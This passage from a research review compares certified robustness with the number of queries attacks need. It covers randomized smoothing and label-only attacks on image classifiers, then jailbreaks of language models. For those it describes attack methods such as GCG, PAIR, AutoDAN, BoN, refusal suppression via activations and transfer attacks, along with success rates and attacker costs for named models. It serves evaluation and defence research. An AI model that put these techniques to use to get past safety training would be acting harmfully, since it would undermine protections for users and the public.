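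Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours. A service that used 100,000 votes per query would need about 61 hours of computing to respond to an attack with 2,000 queries. With 100 votes per query, it would need about five minutes, so a deployed classifier is likely to use far fewer votes than a certificate requires.

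This weakens the rule that no number of queries succeeds within $R$, because the proof covers the ideal classifier $g$, which has infinitely many votes. If the boundary near the image with $R = 0.32$ is flat, the correct class still gets 53% of the votes on average at a distance of 0.30, inside the certified radius. But a majority of 100 votes goes to the wrong class about 23% of the time, so an attacker who submitted the same perturbed image repeatedly would soon get a wrong label. The majority is wrong about 2% of the time with 1,000 votes and practically never with 100,000.

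Cohen and colleagues let the classifier abstain when the vote is close, which keeps the rate of wrong answers below a chosen limit. An attacker can still force it to abstain. On ordinary ImageNet images with $\sigma = 0.25$, it abstained on 12% with 100 votes and on 1% with 10,000.

### Query attacks on a smoothed network

In *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tested smoothing as a practical defence. They attacked a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images with HopSkipJump, SurFree and RayS, three attacks that use only labels, and allowed up to 2,000 queries per image. Each query returned the result of a vote. They found that published work on smoothing used between 100 and 100,000 votes.

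Smoothing the ordinary network lowered its accuracy by 3 points with $\sigma = 0.05$ and by 12 points with $\sigma = 0.15$. RandTrain, a network trained on noisy images and tested with $\sigma = 0.25$, also lost about 12 points but had larger certified radii.

The perturbations that the attacks found were at least 30 times as large as the certified radii. Nor did the certificate predict which version would be hardest to attack:

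- Using fewer votes made the network harder to attack, although it also shrinks the radius that the defender can certify.
- Increasing $\sigma$ allowed larger certificates but added little resistance. RandTrain was no harder to attack than the ordinary network smoothed with $\sigma = 0.15$, and against RayS it did worse than the ordinary network with no smoothing at all.

The factor of 30 doesn't show that the certificates were loose, because the attack's own overshoot could account for nearly all of it. Even if every certified radius equalled the margin, an attack with 2,000 queries would end up much farther out. The linear formula gives a distance of 8.7 times the margin for images of this size, and label-only attacks do worse than the formula. In the half-distortion benchmark, SurFree needed 28 times as much perturbation as a white-box attack on an ordinary ResNet-50, even with 5,000 queries.

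But the smoothed boundary can also be much farther away than the certified radius. For one image, Maho and colleagues found a white-box adversarial example for the unsmoothed network and had to move about another 4.0 in the same direction before the smoothed classifier's label changed. By comparison, DeepFool needed a perturbation of 0.209 to fool an ordinary ResNet-50. The smoothed boundary may be closer in other directions, so this measurement gives only an upper bound on the margin for one image. A white-box attack on the smoothed classifier for all 200 images would have shown how much of the gap came from the certificate and how much from the query attacks.

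### Why fewer votes make the attack harder

The number of votes affects how random the returned labels are near the boundary, where the classes are almost tied, but it doesn't change the ideal smoothed classifier or its margins. With $\sigma = 0.15$, 100 votes and a flat boundary, points within about 0.019 of the boundary get the wrong label at least one time in six. With 100,000 votes, that distance falls to about 0.0006.

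All three attacks use binary search, which assumes that labels are consistent. One wrong label sends the search into the wrong half of the line, and later queries can't correct the mistake. Maho and colleagues found that the end points of such searches clustered around the true boundary only when the number of votes was large.

HopSkipJump is affected most directly because it needs a point almost exactly on the boundary to estimate the normal. It sometimes crashed because every noisy copy of its supposed boundary point got the same label. SurFree relies on a smooth boundary, though it doesn't estimate a normal. RayS was the least affected because it uses binary search only to refine the distance along a direction.

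Random labels alone don't ruin the estimate of the boundary's normal. Estimates from a true boundary point agreed well with and without smoothing, as long as the attacker's noise was larger than the defender's. This suggests that an attack would work better if it repeated queries during the binary search and then used larger steps to estimate the normal. The extra resistance from using few votes is therefore like that from other noise that only confuses queries.

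Smoothing also moves the boundary itself, by an amount that depends on its curvature. If the boundary bends around the image, noise carries more copies across it, and the smoothed boundary is closer than the original. If the wrong class instead forms a bulge that points at the image, most noisy copies miss the bulge, and the smoothed boundary is farther away. Maho and colleagues use an approximation from reliability engineering for the share of copies that cross:

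$$\Pr(\text{cross}) \;\approx\; \frac{\Phi(-\beta)}{\sqrt{(1 + \beta\kappa_1)(1 + \beta\kappa_2)\cdots(1 + \beta\kappa_{d-1})}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the image's distance from the original boundary divided by $\sigma$, and the $\kappa_i$ are the boundary's curvatures in its $d-1$ directions, positive where the boundary bulges towards the image. The smoothed boundary lies where this share is one half.

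A slight curvature in every direction has a large total effect because the product has about 150,000 factors for an ImageNet image. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the noise has a length of about 19, most of it parallel to the boundary. Over that distance, the surface of a ball with a radius of 47 curves away from its tangent plane by about 4. A boundary that looks almost flat on the scale of an ordinary margin could therefore move as much as the boundary in the plotted example.

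### Attacks with their own certificate

Attackers can also use the mathematics of smoothing. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) rates an attack on a smoothed classifier by its certified radius, the distance around the adversarial image within which the classifier is guaranteed to keep returning the wrong class.

*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* rates an image deep inside the wrong class's region as a stronger attack than one that barely crosses the decision boundary.

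Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, take this further. Their attack looks for a centre $x'$ such that the model misclassifies at least a share $p$ of noisy copies of $x'$. In each round, the attacker queries a batch of noisy copies and calculates a lower bound $p_{\text{adv}}$ on the share that the model gets wrong. The attacker can then move the centre towards the original image by up to

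$$\sigma\,\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{adv}}) - \Phi^{-1}(p)\big]$$

without losing the guarantee. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_{\text{adv}} = 0.99$ and $p = 0.9$, the move can be as long as 0.26. Once the attack has finished, each new noisy copy fools the model with a probability of at least 90%, and the attacker doesn't need to test it first.

Extra noise from a defence does little harm to this attack because each round already pools many noisy replies. On CIFAR-10, adding noise to the inputs cut the average success rate of the other black-box attacks from 92% to 30%, while this attack succeeded on 93% of images. However, this attack had no fixed perturbation budget, whereas the others had an $\ell_2$ budget of 5 (ten times the conventional one) or an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1.

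Hong and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained on noisy images, as smoothing requires. The attack's own noise had $\sigma = 0.25$ throughout.

| Noise in training | Distance of the centre from the original | Rounds of queries | Images with a guaranteed attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.34 | 14.35 | 91.21 |
| 0.12 | 6.72 | 23.93 | 88.40 |
| 0.25 | 11.84 | 33.93 | 87.20 |
| 0.50 | 10.12 | 29.57 | 90.60 |

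They take the third row to mean that smoothing with $\sigma = 0.25$ can't have a certified accuracy above 12.80%, because their attack is guaranteed to work on the other 87.20% of images. But certified accuracy always refers to a radius, and the average perturbation in that row was 16.07. With 100,000 votes, smoothing at this noise level can't certify any radius above 0.95, so certified accuracy at the distances involved is zero with or without the attack. The attack provides no evidence against the certificates that exist at radii below 0.95.

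Hong and colleagues ran the attack on the noise-trained network itself, without voting or certification. The third row still gives some information about the smoothed classifier, because the attack and the smoothing use the same noise. If the network misclassifies 90% of noisy copies of $x'$, the correct class gets at most 10% of the votes for $x'$, so the smoothed classifier gets $x'$ wrong too. The average margin on those images is therefore at most 11.84. That is about 12 times the largest possible certificate, so the true margin could still fall anywhere in a wide range.

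The rounds are one of the few published measures of query cost for noise-trained networks. At 1,000 queries per round, the attack on the network trained at 0.25 used about 34,000 queries. The attack on the network trained at 0.50 took fewer rounds, although more noise allows larger certificates. That may be because the attack's noise matched the training noise in only one of the two cases. Hong and colleagues didn't certify individual images, so we can't tell from the table whether images with larger radii took more queries.

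### When labels are enough to certify a model

Smoothing produces a certificate from labels, but the certificate applies to a different model that replaces the original. In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) ask when labels can certify a model without changing it. In their setting, an outside inspector has sample inputs and can query the model for labels. The inspector must estimate the share of inputs that the model misclassifies or that lie within the perturbation budget of its decision boundary.

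The answer depends on the norm, even for a classifier in the plane whose boundary is a straight line. In the $\ell_1$ norm, the points within a budget of 1 form a diamond. A line that cuts the diamond always separates at least one corner from the centre, so querying the centre and the four corners is enough to detect such a line. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the points form a disc, and no finite number of queries is enough, because the answers can always fit both a line that cuts a thin sliver off the disc and a line that just misses it.

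The problem becomes solvable again if the inspector may give either answer when the boundary is at a distance between 1 and $1 + \gamma$. The inspector then queries the corners of a regular polygon that fits between the circles of radius 1 and $1 + \gamma$. The number of corners grows as $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$, and a tolerance of 1% takes 23 queries while a tolerance of 0.01% takes 223.

Tolerance doesn't help with some very simple models, such as a classifier that gives one label to a single point and the other label to everything else. An inspector who doesn't know where the point is will almost certainly never query it, so no finite number of queries can rule out such a point. Randomized smoothing avoids this difficulty because Gaussian noise has zero probability of landing on a single point. The smoothed classifier gives the same label everywhere, and its certificate is valid, but the original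 classifier still has its adversarial example.

Ashtiani and colleagues also connect certification to perfect attacks, which find an adversarial example for every input that has one. If a perfect attack chooses all its queries in advance, the labels at those points are enough to determine whether an adversarial example exists. The attack's failure therefore certifies the input, so certifying an input takes no more queries than attacking it this way. Practical attacks aren't perfect, so their failure doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists.

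Their last theorem shows that, under some technical conditions, if a perfect attack needs only a fixed number of queries per input, a learner can find a robust classifier from a fairly small sample. So if learning a robust classifier takes a very large sample, adversarial examples must be hard to find with queries, even where they exist. The theorem applies to whole families of classifiers in the worst case and doesn't give a query count for any particular network.

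### Comparing attacks with exact distances

An exact solver gives the best possible certificate, which equals the margin. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* used one to check attack distances image by image, on about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, it tested three small architectures, each with ordinary training and two kinds of adversarial training. A linear fit on the attack distance explained 99.2% of the variation in the exact distance on MNIST and 99.7% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the two distances differed by less than one step of an 8-bit pixel value for 98.4% of images.

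For prediction, the consistency of an attack's error matters more than its size. An attack that always overestimated the margin by 10% would be as useful as an exact solver, because anyone could correct for the error. Query attacks may not be this consistent, since the ratio of query distance to white-box distance ranged from 4 to 48 across models in the half-distortion benchmark.

The study didn't test query attacks, though. It used white-box attacks plus random noise, and removing the noise and the weakest gradient attack made almost no difference. The networks had only 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and the ordinarily trained ones got about half of the CIFAR-10 images right. The analysis also left out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases where the solver failed to find the exact distance. If those were unusual images, the agreement could be weaker over the full set.

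Evidence is even scarcer on query attacks against networks trained for deterministic certificates, which involve no sampling. The CIFAR-10 tests by Dong and colleagues included one such network, Convex, and the best query attack did as well against it as the white-box attack did. One network isn't enough to establish whether a larger certificate means more queries.

Researchers have hardly compared certified radii with query counts on the same images, and recent work such as *RRISE* focuses on estimating the radius with less computation. The study with the exact solver released its networks and UG100, a dataset of the closest adversarial examples the solver found. A first test could run HopSkipJump and Square Attack on those networks to measure how well each image's exact margin predicts the number of queries.

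## Does the relation hold for language models?

The relation holds only loosely for language models, and researchers have hardly tested it with query counts. A white-box test that needs little compute predicts fairly well how often a set of compute-heavy attacks will succeed. But the number of attempts a model withstands depends heavily on the attack, and two query attacks can rank the same models differently.

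The attacks here are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Query cost is the number of prompts or attempts needed to get such an answer.

### What replaces the margin

A pixel can change by a tiny amount, but text changes by at least one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure the distance between prompts. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, while rewriting every sentence may preserve it. The margin therefore has no direct counterpart for language models. A certified radius also requires a distance measure, and none of the studies below certifies its models.

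Some studies limit the attacker to adding a fixed number of tokens. Even ten tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 allow more than $10^{44}$ combinations, and changing one token can alter the model's answer unpredictably.

Language models also usually sample their answers, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 90 attempts will succeed about 60% of the time. They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without any jailbreak. None succeeded with one answer per request, but when they sampled 100 answers per request, a language-model judge counted half of the requests as successes and a simple search for refusal phrases counted all of them.

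The chance that an attempt succeeds can differ between requests, and *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats it as unknown. The average chance doesn't determine how many attempts an attacker needs, so this variation matters. Suppose two models both give harmful answers on 1% of first attempts. In the first model, every request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt. In the second, 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. After 90 attempts per request, the attacker has succeeded on about 60% of requests with the first model and still 1% with the second.

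### Who decides that an attack succeeded

An image attack succeeds when the label changes, but someone has to judge whether a language model's answer is harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,040 answers to eight automated judges. One judge rated Llama 2 more vulnerable than Llama 3 (4.4% against 1.9%), and another found the reverse (3.5% against 7.7%). A human annotator found little difference (4.2% against 5.0%). The second judge had mistaken many of Llama 3's refusals for harmful answers, mostly when the requests were about bombs and weapons.

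A judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 such answers, which would make a model that never gave a harmful answer look easy to break. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that noise from judges, small datasets and inconsistent methods can make fair comparison impossible.

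### Predicting expensive attacks with cheap ones

In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to estimate robustness with less compute than a full set of attacks requires. They tested 33 small open models from families such as Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi. Some were ordinary chat models and others had extra safety training.

Their expensive test combined six attacks, which together tried 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests:

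| Attack | How it produces prompts | Prompts per request |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Uses the model's gradients to choose added tokens | 250 |
| AmpleGCG | Generates similar additions with a separate model | 200 |
| Human jailbreaks | Uses templates written by people | 112 |
| AutoDAN | Evolves prompts by genetic search | 100 |
| BEAST | Builds an addition token by token | 40 |
| PAIR | Has a second language model revise the prompt | 25 |

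If any of the 727 prompts worked, the attack on that request counted as a success.

Beyer and colleagues compared this result with three proxies that need little compute. Direct prompting sends the harmful request unchanged. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer. The third proxy, an embedding-space attack, needs white-box access. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The attack adjusts those numbers by gradient descent, even to values that match no real token. It is the closest equivalent of PGD on images, because the numbers can change by any small amount. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues studied this kind of attack on open-source models in *Soft Prompt Threats*.

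The embedding-space attack's success rate had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with that of the full set. Direct prompting had the highest rank correlation, at 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two proxies. (In the version presented at a workshop, Beyer and colleagues give 0.86 and 0.97 as the headline figures.)

Direct prompting ranks the models well but gives a poor linear fit. It generally succeeded on fewer than 5% of requests, except on models that the full set of attacks broke almost every time. It needs at least 50 requests to rank models better than the embedding-space attack does. A model that answers 2% of harmful requests would appear perfectly safe in two out of three tests with 20 requests, but almost never in tests with 300.

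The proxies take far less computation than the full set. On one H100 processor, the full set took 1,731 seconds per request, the embedding-space attack about 5, and each of the other proxies about 1. For 300 requests, that is about six days, 25 minutes and 5 minutes respectively.

Direct prompting is a black-box test, so the correlation of 0.94 doesn't show that white-box robustness predicts black-box robustness. The correlation of 0.87 is better evidence, but about a third of the prompts in the full set came from GCG, which is also a white-box attack. All the tests also used the same two automated judges, whose errors could make the results agree more than they should.

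These correlations also do not reflect how many queries an attack needs. A model gets the same score whether it first gives a harmful answer on the first of the 727 prompts or only on the last. Beyer and colleagues report success rates for the embedding-space attack, not the size of the change it needed. That size could serve as a kind of margin, but it is unknown whether models with larger margins of this kind take more attempts to break.

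### The same models under gradient and query attacks

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, came closest to repeating the image experiments. They trained language models as classifiers for tasks such as recognizing spam, so they didn't need a judge. They then attacked the models with GCG and two black-box methods, BEAST and a search that adds random tokens.

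On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, some larger models were easier to fool than smaller ones. The black-box attacks produced similarly mixed trends with model size. Howe and colleagues plot these trends but don't report a correlation between attacks.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested chat models with GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, a black-box attack that picks from eight fixed templates. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded within ten steps.

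| Model | GCG (white-box) | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, base | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 | 97 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73 | 97 | 94 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67 | 75 | 83 |
| Tulu 3, RLVR | 54 | 79 | 90 |
| Tulu 3, DPO | 52 | 75 | 67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 98 | 86 |
| Tulu 3, SFT | 31 | 42 | 50 |

(SFT, DPO and RLVR are successive stages of training after the base model.)

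The rank correlation calculated from these figures is 0.71 between GCG and PAIR and 0.92 between GCG and JailBroken. As with the image benchmarks, extreme models account for part of the agreement. Without the two models that every attack broke almost every time, the correlations fall to 0.38 and 0.82.

Most of the disagreement comes from the two Qwen3 models. SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, which made it harder to break with PAIR but much easier with GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this training used prompts in natural language, whereas GCG finds strings of tokens unlike anything in the training data. Among the other seven models, GCG and JailBroken give the same order, and PAIR differs only by a tie.

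Ehghaghi and colleagues also measured how much computation an attack needs to succeed on half of the requests. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the computation needed rose 20-fold for GCG and 2.8-fold for JailBroken. Most of GCG's increase comes from running a model about 15 times as large, and little from extra steps.

The four Tulu models are the same size, so computation is a better guide to the number of attempts. JailBroken needed 9.2 trillion operations for the base model, 25.7 for RLVR, 40.9 for DPO and 52.4 for SFT. The models rank in the same order by GCG's success rate, although RLVR and DPO are too close to separate. These are about the closest published data to a comparison of query cost with white-box robustness on the same language models, and they cover only four versions of one model.

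### Whether gradient attacks are strong enough

GCG did worse than both black-box attacks on seven of the nine models and tied with them on the other two, so its results understate what an attacker with white-box access can do.

One reason is that Ehghaghi and colleagues gave GCG only ten steps with 128 candidates each, or 1,280 candidates. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard setting as 500 steps with 512 candidates each, which is 200 times as many candidates. But the paper also calls current gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" and notes that people often outperform automated attacks.

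Wan and colleagues compared two white-box attacks, GCG and a method that suppresses refusals by altering the model's internal activations. On the same two Llama models, the activation method's success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's, depending on the model and the judge. That method changes the model as well as the input, so it isn't a direct replacement for PGD or AutoAttack. Still, a low GCG success rate is weak evidence that a language model is robust to an attacker who has its weights.

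### Attempts needed per model

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counted how many times each attack had to call the target model, with at most 100 calls allowed per request. It counted each failure as 100 calls. In the table, BoN repeatedly submits random variations of a prompt, and TAP is a branching version of PAIR.

| Model | BoN | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.0 | 32.8 | 10.9 |
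| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.4 | 28.5 | 16.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 37.2 | 69.5 | 61.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.9 | 78.8 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o | 64.2 | 29.2 | 27.5 |

GPT-4o was the hardest model to break with BoN but the second easiest with PAIR. The rank correlation between the two attacks is only 0.2, though five models are too few for a precise estimate. Another attack, ReNeLLM, needed an average of between 2.5 and 7.1 calls for each model.

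No single white-box score could predict both the BoN and the PAIR rankings. *HarmBench* (2024) had already reported that every attack did badly on at least one model and that every model was weak against at least one attack.

Different image attacks tend to give more similar robustness rankings than different jailbreaks do, because image attacks usually search the same small region around an image, and a wide margin between the image and the decision boundary hinders all of them. Jailbreaks share no such region. PAIR searches for persuasive wording, while BoN tries random variations of a prompt, so safety training may protect against one and not the other. The image results therefore apply best to language models that differ greatly in general resistance to harmful requests, as the Tulu base and SFT models do.

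### Closed models

Almost all public evidence on the most capable closed models comes from black-box tests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a domain. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

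These figures assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, and an expert could do better. They also cover the filters and monitors around a model, which a white-box test of the model alone would leave out.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a safeguard fails on a single attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, its November 2026 figures were 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second to have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. The real numbers could be very different if the chance varies between requests.

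Outsiders can also use transfer attacks on closed models. Ehghaghi and colleagues simulated such an attack by running GCG on Qwen2.5-0.5B and sending the resulting prompts to Qwen3-8B. The attack succeeded on 99% of requests against the small model but only 15% against the larger one, where its success rate soon levelled off as the number of steps increased.
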